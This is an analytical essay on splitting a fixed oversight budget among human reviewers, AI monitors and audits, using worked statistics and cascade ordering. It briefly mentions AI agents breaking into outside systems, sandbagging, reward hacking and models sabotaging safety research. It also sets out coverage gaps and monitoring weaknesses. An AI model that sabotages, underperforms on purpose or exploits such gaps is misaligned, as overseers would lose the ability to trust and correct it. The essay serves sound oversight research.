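# Allocating a fixed oversight budget across human reviewers, automated monitors and audits

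## The three kinds of checker and what the budget has to buy

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems do, and what their developers do with them, to find and stop behaviour that breaks the rules. The companies that build AI models, usually called labs, oversee their own systems and their customers, and regulators oversee the labs. None of them can check everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates, using figures published by the lab Anthropic, that AI systems on one of its internal platforms produce 50 to 100 million records of work a week, of which people read about 50. An overseer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose how much to spend on people who read cases, software that screens them, and finding out whether the checking works.

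### What needs checking

The most familiar case is a customer conversation in which someone asks a public model for help with something forbidden. The lab wants the model to refuse or, if it doesn't, wants to find out. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that the main danger in cybercrime is that attackers can now work faster, against more targets, with fewer resources.

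Labs also have to watch their own AI agents, which are models that run commands, edit code and start other programs. The record of an agent's session is called a transcript. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns that a model with aims its developer did not intend could use its access to sabotage work such as research into the risks it poses.

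Training environments are the simulated tasks in which a model earns reward for success. The fault often lies in the task, since a model learns to cheat if the environment rewards cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, partly because a person had to rule on every environment the software flagged.

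The last things to check are a developer's own claims about safety, such as Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's systems pose. The checker has to assess one long argument rather than screen a stream of cases, and the developer holds much of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied on public evidence and a nonpublic supplement from Anthropic when it examined part of that report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

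In all four settings, a violation is a case the overseer wants to catch: an answer to a harmful request, an unauthorised action, a broken environment, or a claim that does not hold up.

### Reviewers, monitors and audits

A reviewer is a person who reads a case and judges whether it is a violation. Reviewers can handle cases that nobody foresaw and can ask for context, but they are slow and expensive. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a paper on grading voice assistants, allows a trained rater six to eight minutes for a five-minute conversation. Three raters who each score 100 conversations a week need about 35 hours in total, while a pair of AI models does the job for a few dollars. The paper's plan still uses people for the two most contentious criteria and for a 10% spot check on the rest.

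Human reviewers typically err through inattention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, but the company also found that an automated check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Those users were busy with their own work and had no training as reviewers. Trained staff make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

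A monitor is an automated classifier or AI model that screens cases and flags some. It can run continuously on nearly everything, and a simple one costs almost nothing per case, but one that reasons at length can be expensive. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a monitor that used 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times as much when the agent was of a type that activates only part of its network at each step. Monitors raise many false alarms, and their misses tend to cluster, since a program that overlooks one case will probably overlook similar ones. Pistillo and colleagues add that an AI monitor may share blind spots with the AI it watches.

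In an audit, internal or outside auditors periodically examine whether the checking system exists, covers what it should and works. Audits are slow, and their price depends little on the number of cases. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

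Of the three checkers, only audits can find activity that never reaches a reviewer or a monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from contractors who were giving feedback on models, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Counting flags would not have revealed the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators look for exempt traffic, incomplete records, and sorting rules that send high-risk activity to the weaker monitor. Auditors' typical error is to see only what the auditee lets them see, and their findings describe the system only as it was on the day they looked.

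### Why 90 violations come with 50,000 flags

A hypothetical lab has $60,000 a week to spend on oversight. Its agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, 100 of which are violations. A cheap monitor costs $0.01 a transcript, catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of harmless transcripts. A strong monitor costs $0.50 a transcript, also catches 90% of violations, and flags 1% of harmless transcripts. A human reviewer costs $40 a transcript, catches 90% of violations and almost never mistakes a harmless transcript for a violation. Five measures describe the result of running the cheap monitor on every transcript.

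| Measure | Definition | Cheap monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are violations | 0.01% |
| Coverage | Share of activity that reaches the checker at all | 100% |
| Recall | Share of the violations reaching the checker that it catches | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that it flags | 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are violations | 0.18% |

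The last line surprises people. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, which is 49,995. The total is 50,085 flags, and only one in about 556 is real. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When violations are rare, harmless cases dominate that formula. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 harmless transcripts.

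The same monitor has much higher precision where faults are common. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various problems. If one environment in ten is faulty, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 67%. A lab that judged the monitor on environments and then bought it for agent transcripts would find it much less precise there, because faults are rarer.

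Now for the money. Reading every transcript would cost $40 million a week. Spending the whole $60,000 on reviewers buys 1,500 transcripts chosen at random, and these contain a violation about one week in seven. Running the cheap monitor on everything costs $10,000 and leaves enough for 1,250 reviews, against a pile of flags that would cost $2 million to read. If the reviewers pick from the pile at random they catch about two violations a week. (Passing the flags through the strong monitor first does much better, provided the two monitors make different mistakes.)

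Reviewer capacity limits how many false alarms a lab can tolerate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores monitors by how much they catch at the false positive rate reviewers can handle. With 1,250 reviews a week, the hypothetical lab can handle a rate of about 0.12%. Some monitors cannot reach a rate that low at any setting. A monitor typically gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold, so if 1% of harmless cases receive the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

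The real proportions are more extreme than the example's. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which software filters and summarises before people read about 50. The example's 90% recall figures are illustrative and less reliable. In Anthropic's April tests, one monitor flagged between 72% and 97% of misbehaving transcripts, depending on the test set. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of human reviewers at the end of such a pipeline.

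### Several budgets at once

The $60,000 stands for at least four budgets: money, reviewer hours, computing, and the delay that users will tolerate. Buying more computing is fairly easy, but adding reviewer hours is slow because someone has to find, clear and train the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that review teams cannot grow quickly in the middle of an incident. At 50 reviews a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take nearly two years.

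Spending more on computing can reduce the reviewer hours needed, up to a point. Each percentage point cut from the false positive rate removes about 10,000 flags, which would cost $400,000 to review. Running the strong monitor on everything instead of the cheap one would cost an extra $490,000 a week and save $1.6 million in review costs. That is well worth it for a lab that would otherwise review every flag, but a lab with only $60,000 can't afford it.

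Delay is the hardest problem to fix with money. The forum essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes oversight that produces too few judgments for the money from oversight that produces them too late. Hiring more reviewers fixes the first problem and shortens the queue, but it doesn't make each careful review any faster. Automated monitors can also be slow. The monitor in *The Agent Knew* took 33 seconds per call when it handled calls one at a time, so an agent that waited for a verdict on each of 200 actions would spend nearly two hours waiting.

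Interruptions also use up people's patience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve action after action stop paying close attention. A lab that saves money by sending more questions to its users may get very little checking from them.

### Detecting, blocking and deterring

Detecting means finding out that a violation has happened. Blocking means stopping it before it takes effect. Deterring means making the overseen party less inclined to try, which depends on how likely discovery is and how severe the consequences would be.

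Labs do much of their internal checking by offline monitoring, which examines an agent's actions after they have happened, so it can detect them but not block them. Detection can come months after the action. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January in a set of transcripts that an earlier search for unauthorised access to real computer systems had missed. It came across the set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan passed 9.2 million of them to an AI model for closer reading. Even when detection is fast, the agent may keep running. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

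Anthropic itself calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible damage. Its newer classifier for test environments checks an action before it runs. If the classifier detects an attempt to break out, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. As a result, every false alarm now stops legitimate work. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests such checks on agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, treats misses and false alarms as unequal because a miss lets a violation go ahead, while a false alarm takes up a person's attention. It recommends one setting for overseers who must save money and another for those who must miss as little as possible.

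Whether a catch rate is good enough depends on the aim. Suppose the hypothetical lab catches, on average, two of 100 violations a week. If the aim is to block violations, that is a failure, because 98 go through. But if all 100 come from the same defect in the same model, the lab has an 87% chance of catching at least one in any given week, and one may be enough to start an investigation. Anthropic uses this reasoning to support offline monitoring, arguing that a misaligned model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once and so would probably leave evidence. This argument holds only if the attempts are roughly independent and the damage is recoverable.

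An overseer who wants to block harmful actions needs a fast monitor with wide coverage. One who wants to detect them can read a sample more slowly and closely. Deterrence works only on parties that know about the checking and care about the result. Customers and companies may, but it is much less certain that AI agents respond to the prospect of being caught as people do. Penalties can't deter a broken training environment, because it is not aware of them.

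### What more money cannot find

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that oversight is mostly a matter of quality per unit of cost. It focuses on cases where a person could understand any given action after enough work, but there are far too many actions to spend that work on each. For example, a good engineer with a week to study a large body of code could probably tell whether an agent's change to it introduces a security hole. The essay treats such cases as more central than actions that no human could understand, which discussions of very capable AI tend to dwell on. The main constraint is then the budget per action, which in the running example is six cents a transcript, or 0.15% of the cost of one human review. Better techniques let the overseer see more for the same six cents.

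The essay concedes that some actions would be too subtle to judge even with a whole project's budget, and that for these there is no difference between "too expensive" and "impossible". It argues that such actions will probably matter less for the first dangerous models, which may not be much smarter than people. Geoffrey Irving, who works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, agreed in a comment but said that obfuscated arguments complicate this. These are long chains of reasoning with a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate.

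Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a more ordinary difficulty. An agent that wanted to slow down safety research could write buggy scripts or propose dull experiments. Anthropic admits that such actions may look like innocent errors, and rates monitoring as only a weak protection against them. It relies mainly on the expectation that sandbagging frequent enough to do serious harm would visibly affect the quality of the work, which its researchers watch closely. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on researchers noticing an overall pattern rather than on a reviewer finding evidence in any single transcript.

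The quantitative view fits most of what labs check today, because a competent person with enough time can recognise a forbidden answer, an unauthorised command or a task that rewards cheating. It fits badly when the violation lies in the intent behind an ordinary-looking mistake. In such cases, another $40 review of the same transcript adds almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on controlled experiments on the model or tighter limits on what it is allowed to access.

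## Measuring what each checker costs, covers and misses

The running example assumes that the cheap monitor catches 90% of violations. A real lab has to measure that rate, as well as which activity each checker sees, what a check costs and how often the checker raises a false alarm. Coverage comes first, because knowing the catch rate is of little use if half the activity never reaches the monitor.

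### Coverage and cost

The lab first lists every stream of activity, including customer conversations, coding agents, the subagents they start, evaluation runs, training runs and contractors' sessions. For each stream, it needs to know the weekly volume, whether anyone logs it, and which monitor, if any, reads it. The lab should build the list from computing bills or access records, because the monitoring system has no record of streams that never reach it. When Anthropic widened the search that had missed its January incident, it included subagent logs, training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

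*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* collects several examples of gaps in coverage. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code and missed all calls to subagents. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault within a day and has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A small gap is reassuring only if violations are no more common inside it than elsewhere. In the running example, 0.1% of traffic is 1,000 transcripts, which could hold all 100 violations.

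A stream that the monitor reads can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimated that the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, because some sessions had reset or ended early. If 10% of activity is missing and a monitor catches 90% of the violations in the rest, it catches 81% overall, and fewer if violations cluster in the missing part. An easy way to test coverage is to send a harmless, marked transcript down each stream and check whether it reaches the monitor.

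The full cost of a check includes the work it creates for the next checker. The cheap monitor costs one cent a transcript to run, but it flags 5% of transcripts. If reviewers read every flag, that adds about $2.00 a transcript, bringing the full cost to $2.01. The strong monitor costs 50 cents a transcript to run and adds 40 cents of review, for a full cost of $0.90. If the lab reads only a fixed number of flags, extra flags don't increase its spending, but they make each review less likely to find anything. The $40 cost of a human review should also include training, supervision and the time spent gathering context, as well as reading time.

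Audits are harder to price in advance. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and using AI models to help read them cost roughly $400,000. That is more than six weeks of the hypothetical lab's entire oversight budget.

### Why random checks rarely find a miss

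False positives are easy to measure because every one of them is a flag. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the cheap monitor's 50,085 flags, picked at random, for $8,000. They have a 70% chance of finding no violations. Even then, they would learn that nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the false positive rate must be close to the share of transcripts flagged, about 5%. Precision takes more reading to estimate, since reviewers find only one violation per 556 flags on average.

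The flags used to estimate precision have to be drawn at random. Reviewers looking for violations will sensibly read the highest-scoring flags first, but the precision they see then applies only to those flags. Reviewers' mistakes also carry over into the estimate.

Misses are much harder to count, because they are among the transcripts that nobody flagged. The obvious method is to review cases picked at random, regardless of their risk score. If a share *p* of cases are violations, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. An overseer who finds nothing in *n* checks can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*.

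In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

The cheap monitor leaves 949,915 transcripts unflagged, and 10 of them, about one in 95,000, are violations. At that rate, reviewers who made no mistakes would have to read about 285,000 unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, which would cost $11.4 million.

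The lab's whole weekly budget buys 1,500 reviews. If it used them all on unflagged transcripts and found no violations, it could conclude that fewer than 0.2% of all unflagged transcripts were violations, which still allows for 1,900 misses. Since the monitor caught 90 violations, its recall could be anywhere from under 5% to 100%.

Random checks work far better where violations are common. Suppose the same monitor screens 1,000 training environments, 100 of them faulty, and passes 865, including 10 faulty ones. Randomly reviewing about 260 of those it passed, at a cost of $10,400, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty environment.

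### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the lab places a known violation among real cases and records whether the checkers catch it. If the monitor flags 180 of 200 seeded violations, its measured recall is 90%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points, calculated as 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200). The formula doesn't include the base rate, so 200 tests measure recall as precisely when one real transcript in 10,000 is a violation as when one in ten is. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

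Running 200 tests through the cheap monitor costs $2. Nearly all the expense is in writing good tests, which the lab can reuse whenever someone changes the system. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic acknowledges that it has occasionally updated its monitors' filters without evaluating the effect on recall.

Measured recall also depends on how far the lab follows each test. In the running example, the 180 flagged tests are mixed in with about 50,000 other flags, and reviewers can read only 1,250 flags in total. Four or five of the tests reach a reviewer, and the reviewers catch about four. So the monitor's recall is 90%, but the recall of the whole system is 2%.

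Many airports use seeded tests on baggage screeners. The technique, called threat image projection, adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners who score too low must take extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is good enough for comparing groups, but for decisions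 about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 tests per screener, depending on the period.

Those numbers are hard for a small review team to reach. The airport placed tests in 2.9% of bags. If the hypothetical lab used tests for the same share of its 1,250 weekly reviews and split the reviews evenly among ten reviewers, each reviewer would need more than six months to complete 100 tests.

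The airport also had people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 attempts that hid it in baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. However, screeners caught a larger share of projected images than of real items. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% on projected images should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

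One reason is that some of the projected images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a random sample of 600 images. They judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario. In interviews, they described guns lying on top of a small purse, where anyone would notice them. A screener can pass such a test by recognising the fake instead of the weapon. Seeing the same images repeatedly may also inflate scores. Average scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the data could not separate better skills from better memory of the images. The paper advises airports to replace the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

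AI labs face the same difficulty. A synthetic transcript may be more blatant than a real violation, or its style may give it away. Anthropic found that its training monitors reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model reward without doing the task properly, and a smaller share when testers made the hacks harder to spot. Neither result establishes the monitors' recall on future hacks, because nobody knows how closely either test set resembles what models will produce next. A lab can reduce this uncertainty by building tests from real past violations and reporting results separately for easy and hard cases.

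Seeded tests are more reliable when they compare two monitors, since both face the same cases. METR found that giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Even if the tests were somewhat too easy, a difference that large is good evidence that access to the reasoning helps.

### Dividing checks among groups of cases

Every review spent on measurement is one that the lab can't spend on its most suspicious cases, so it pays to measure efficiently. One way is to sort cases into groups, or strata, and sample some more heavily than others. Statisticians have a standard rule for getting the most accurate overall estimate from a given budget. The number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to:

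stratum size × standard deviation ÷ √(cost per check)

For a yes-or-no judgment, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of violations in the stratum. It is small when almost every case is harmless and largest when half are violations.

Suppose a lab wants to estimate how many of its 10,000 training environments are faulty. It expects few faults in the 9,000 environments of a familiar type and many in the 1,000 of a new type. With $13,000, it can afford 325 checks at $40 each.

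| Stratum | Size | Expected share faulty | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type | 9,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 900 | 225 |
| New type | 1,000 | 20% | 0.4 | 400 | 100 |

Sampling in proportion to size alone would put only about 33 checks into the new type. To get an equally accurate estimate that way, the lab would need about 480 checks in total, at an extra cost of $6,200. If a new environment took four times as long to check, at $160 per check, its weight under the rule would halve, and the same budget would cover about 172 checks of familiar environments and 38 of new ones.

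The lab has to guess the violation rates before it starts. A stratum it wrongly believes to be clean would get no checks, so it makes sense to set a minimum for each stratum and adjust the allocation as results come in. The rule is also only for estimating a total. A lab that wanted to *catch* as many faulty environments as possible would use all 325 checks on the new type, where one in five is faulty, and would learn nothing about the rest.

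Stratifying also helps with rare violations, though not enough. If the hypothetical lab treats flagged and unflagged transcripts as two strata, then under the rule, it would sample the flagged ones about 13 times as densely. Estimating the weekly number of violations to within about 50 would then take roughly 43,000 reviews instead of 160,000, and would still cost $1.7 million.

### Correcting many machine ratings with a few human ones

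A lab can also combine a monitor's many ratings with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this and still get a valid confidence interval, whatever model supplies the machine ratings. The method uses the human ratings to estimate the machine's average error and subtracts that error from the machine's result.

Suppose a strong monitor rates 10,000 training environments and marks 11% as faulty. Reviewers then read another 400, chosen at random, of which the monitor has marked 44 as faulty. The reviewers clear six of the 44 and find two faulty ones that the monitor missed, for a total of 40. The monitor has overstated the rate by 4 in 400, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all the environments is 10%.

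The 400 human ratings alone would also have given 10%, but with a margin of about 2.9 points either way. The combined estimate has a margin of about 1.5 points, because the reviewers only have to measure how often the monitor is wrong, and it is wrong in 2% of cases. Human reviewers alone would need about 1,500 reviews to reach the same precision. The monitor's ratings cost $5,000 and save about $44,000 in reviewer time.

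*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

estimate = λ × (average machine rating of the unlabelled cases) + average of (human rating − λ × machine rating) over the labelled cases

λ sets how much weight the machine gets. It is 1 in the example above, and at 0 the formula ignores the machine. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even if the machine is biased, and a suitable λ guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the human ratings alone. "Unbiased" means that the estimate matches, on average, what the reviewers would have found if they had rated every case. If they would have overlooked one fault in ten, the estimate will, on average, leave out that tenth too.

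How many cases should people read? Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the answer for any pair of raters, one cheap and weak, the other expensive and strong. If the strong rater reads cases at random, the best share for it to read is:

√[(weak rater's cost ÷ strong rater's cost) × *E* ÷ (*V* − *E*)]

Here *E* is the weak rater's average squared error and *V* is the variance of the strong rater's ratings. In the example, the costs are $0.50 and $40, *E* is 0.02 and *V* is 0.09, so people should read about 6% of the environments. When some cases are harder than others, people should read the hard ones more often, in proportion to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error on each. The logic is the same as sampling strata in proportion to their standard deviation. Above a certain level of expected error, the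 strong rater should read every case.

To test the method, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1, another chatbot from 2023. The weak rater was a small AI model, and the strong rater was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by a larger one. The method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have needed. When the data included only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%.

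Those savings relied on settings borrowed from comparisons of other chatbots. A lab with no such data can work out the settings by having the strong rater label the first 200 cases. In the experiments, this still beat using the strong rater alone, but by less. On a question-answering task with human ratings, choosing the hard cases was little better than choosing at random, because the weak rater's estimates of its uncertainty barely varied between cases.

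The method does little for very rare violations. It requires *E* to be smaller than *V*, which roughly means that the monitor must make fewer errors than a rater who calls every case harmless. In the running example, that rater would misjudge 100 transcripts in a million. The cheap monitor misjudges 50,005, nearly all of them false alarms, and the strong monitor 10,009. Both monitors are useful for finding violations, but treating their flags as correct would make an estimate of the violation rate worse. Prediction-powered methods are therefore better suited to measuring faulty training environments or the quality of ordinary answers than sabotage by agents. A lab with several monitors at different prices can use the method in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which chooses among the monitors and human labels under a single budget.

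### What published figures leave out

Outsiders have even less information than the labs do. GovAI concluded in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had not published enough for outsiders to judge the overall effectiveness of their offline monitoring, and it knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

Both companies run seeded tests using synthetic transcripts of harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic also says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its pipeline. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This has the advantage of measuring recall on real cases rather than synthetic ones, but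 it is an easy test if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour.

GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

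For the hypothetical lab, the first three figures would be 100%, 2.2% and 90%. Multiplying them shows that the lab catches about 2% of violations. Publishing only the monitor's 90% flag rate would make the lab look excellent. The fourth figure matters most for damage that can't be undone.

The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check from outside, because each company writes its own attacks and has some reason to prefer ones its monitors can catch. It would help if companies published a sample of the attacks or let outsiders write some of them. If companies followed all five recommendations, an outsider could estimate how much a company catches, but would still need false positive rates and costs, which the list omits, to judge whether the same money could catch more.

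## Arranging the checks in stages

How much an overseer catches for its money depends heavily on which checker reviews which cases. In a cascade, the overseer runs a cheap check on every case, then runs each later, more expensive check only on the cases the previous check flagged. The table compares a cascade with three simpler ways for the hypothetical lab to spend its $60,000 a week.

| Arrangement | Human reviews | Violations caught | Cost per violation caught |
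|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read random transcripts | 1,500 | 0.14 | $444,000 |
| Cheap monitor reads everything, reviewers read random flags | 1,250 | 2.0 | $30,000 |
| Strong monitor reads 66,400 random transcripts, reviewers read every flag | 670 | 5.4 | $11,000 |
| Cheap monitor, then strong monitor, then reviewers | 581 | 73 | $800 |

In the cascade, the cheap monitor reads all 1,000,000 transcripts for $10,000 and flags 50,085, of which 90 are violations. The strong monitor reads the flagged transcripts for about $25,000 and forwards 81 of the violations to reviewers, along with 1% of the false alarms (about 500 transcripts). Reviewers read these 581 transcripts for about $23,200 and catch 73 violations. The total cost is about $58,300.

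Running the strong monitor on every transcript would cost $500,000. Here it runs on only a twentieth of them, and violations are 18 times as common in that group as in the full stream. A transcript that reaches a reviewer has a one in seven chance of being a violation. The lab pays for fewer than half as many reviews as in the second arrangement and catches 36 times as many violations.

The calculation assumes that the checkers err independently, so a false alarm from the cheap monitor does not make a false alarm from the strong one more likely. This is the assumption in the example most likely to fail in practice.

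### Which check goes first

If the strong monitor ran first and the cheap one second, the same 581 transcripts would reach the reviewers, who would catch the same 73 violations. This order would cost about $523,000.

There is a general rule for finding the cheapest order when the checks are independent and a case drops out as soon as one of them clears it. The overseer should run the checks in increasing order of:

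cost of the check ÷ probability that it clears a case

The ratio is about 0.011 for the cheap monitor ($0.01 ÷ 0.95), 0.51 for the strong monitor and 40 for a reviewer, so the cascade's stages are already in the right order.

The proof compares two neighbouring checks, A and B. Check A costs *a* per case and clears a share *p* of the cases it reads, while B costs *b* and clears a share *q*. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* per case, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*, so running A first is cheaper when *a*/*p* is less than *b*/*q*. Swapping any two neighbours that break this rule saves money, so the cheapest order is the one with no such pair left.

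The cheapest check doesn't always belong first. Suppose a keyword filter costs one cent per transcript and clears 20% of transcripts, while a monitor costs two cents and clears 95%. Cost divided by the share cleared is $0.05 for the filter and $0.021 for the monitor, so the monitor should go first. That order costs an average of 2.05 cents per transcript, compared with 2.6 cents if the filter goes first.

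The rule comes from factory inspection, and Grieshop (1972) recounts its history in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*. In 1959, Price posed the problem of testing manufactured items at the least cost when an item that fails any test goes no further. Price solved it by working out the cost of every possible order, and ten tests have 3.6 million orders. In 1960, Mitten proved that it is enough to divide each test's cost by its probability of rejecting an item and sort the tests by that ratio. In oversight, a case leaves the sequence when a check clears it, rather than when it fails one, but the mathematics is identical. Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, class the problem as a special case of a standard scheduling problem.

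Mitten's rule minimises the cost of a given set of checks. It doesn't determine whether a check is worth having, and it doesn't account for delay. The rule assumes that the checkers' errors are independent, but shared errors could not change the order here because the three checkers' prices are so far apart.

### Which cases go on to the next stage

A monitor usually produces a score, so someone has to decide which scores send a case to the next stage. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a result occurs among violations than among harmless cases. The cheap monitor flags 90% of violations and 5% of harmless transcripts, so its flag has a ratio of 18. The strong monitor's flag has a ratio of 90. If the monitors err independently, their ratios can be multiplied.

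If both monitors read every transcript, there would be four possible results:

| Cheap monitor | Strong monitor | Likelihood ratio | Violations | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 1,620 | 81 | 500 |
| Clears | Flags | 9.5 | 9 | 9,499 |
| Flags | Clears | 1.8 | 9 | 49,495 |
| Clears | Clears | 0.011 | 1 | 940,406 |

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the best policy is to escalate cases in order of likelihood ratio, highest first. No other rule catches more violations for the same number of false alarms. For example, a lab that escalates the third row but not the second could drop part of the third row, containing 9,499 harmless transcripts and about two violations, and escalate the whole second row instead, gaining nine violations. Any rule that skips a higher ratio for a lower one can be improved by the same kind of swap. Counting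 flags is such a rule, because it treats the two middle rows as equal even though transcripts in one are five times as likely to be violations as those in the other.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the lemma to monitors that block an agent's actions before they take effect. For any miss rate the overseer will accept, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the fewest wrongly blocked actions. The paper also shows that more information never worsens the best achievable trade-off, although a real monitor may use the information badly.

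A lab doesn't need to know the likelihood ratios if its monitor's scores put cases in the same order, but it does need to take care when merging streams with different base rates. The cheap monitor has a likelihood ratio of 18 on both training environments and agent transcripts, yet its flags are right far more often on training environments. A shared queue should therefore rank cases by the probability of a violation, weighted by how much harm each could do.

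### The older case of port inspection

Customs agencies faced the same problem with shipping containers, because there were too many to open them all. In *Optimal sequential inspection policies* (2010), Boros, Goldberg and colleagues looked for the best way to combine document checks, radiation sensors and manual searches within a budget. They used four hypothetical sensors that cost $0.32, $0.92, $57 and $176 per container, and a manual inspection that cost $600 and always found the threat.

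The cheapest policy in the study that detected at least 81.5% of threats cost about $12 per container on average. With the same budget, random manual inspections would open 2% of containers and find 2% of threats.

For a fixed set of sensor readings, their rule for manual inspection is to rank the readings by likelihood ratio and open containers from the highest ratio down until the money runs out, which follows the same logic as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Deciding which sensor to use next is harder, because even four yes-or-no sensors allow more than a billion possible decision trees. Boros and colleagues avoided listing them all by building good policies out of smaller good policies, and found the best policy for every possible budget in under eight seconds.

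Their policies are decision trees, in which each reading determines the next step. A container with an alarming first reading can go directly to manual inspection, one with a reassuring reading can leave, and only the doubtful ones need the expensive sensors. An AI lab could likewise send the items with the cheap monitor's most extreme scores straight to a reviewer. The results assume that the sensors err independently and that manual inspection is perfect. Both assumptions are generous, and the second doesn't hold for the lab, whose reviewers miss one violation in ten.

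### What each stage loses

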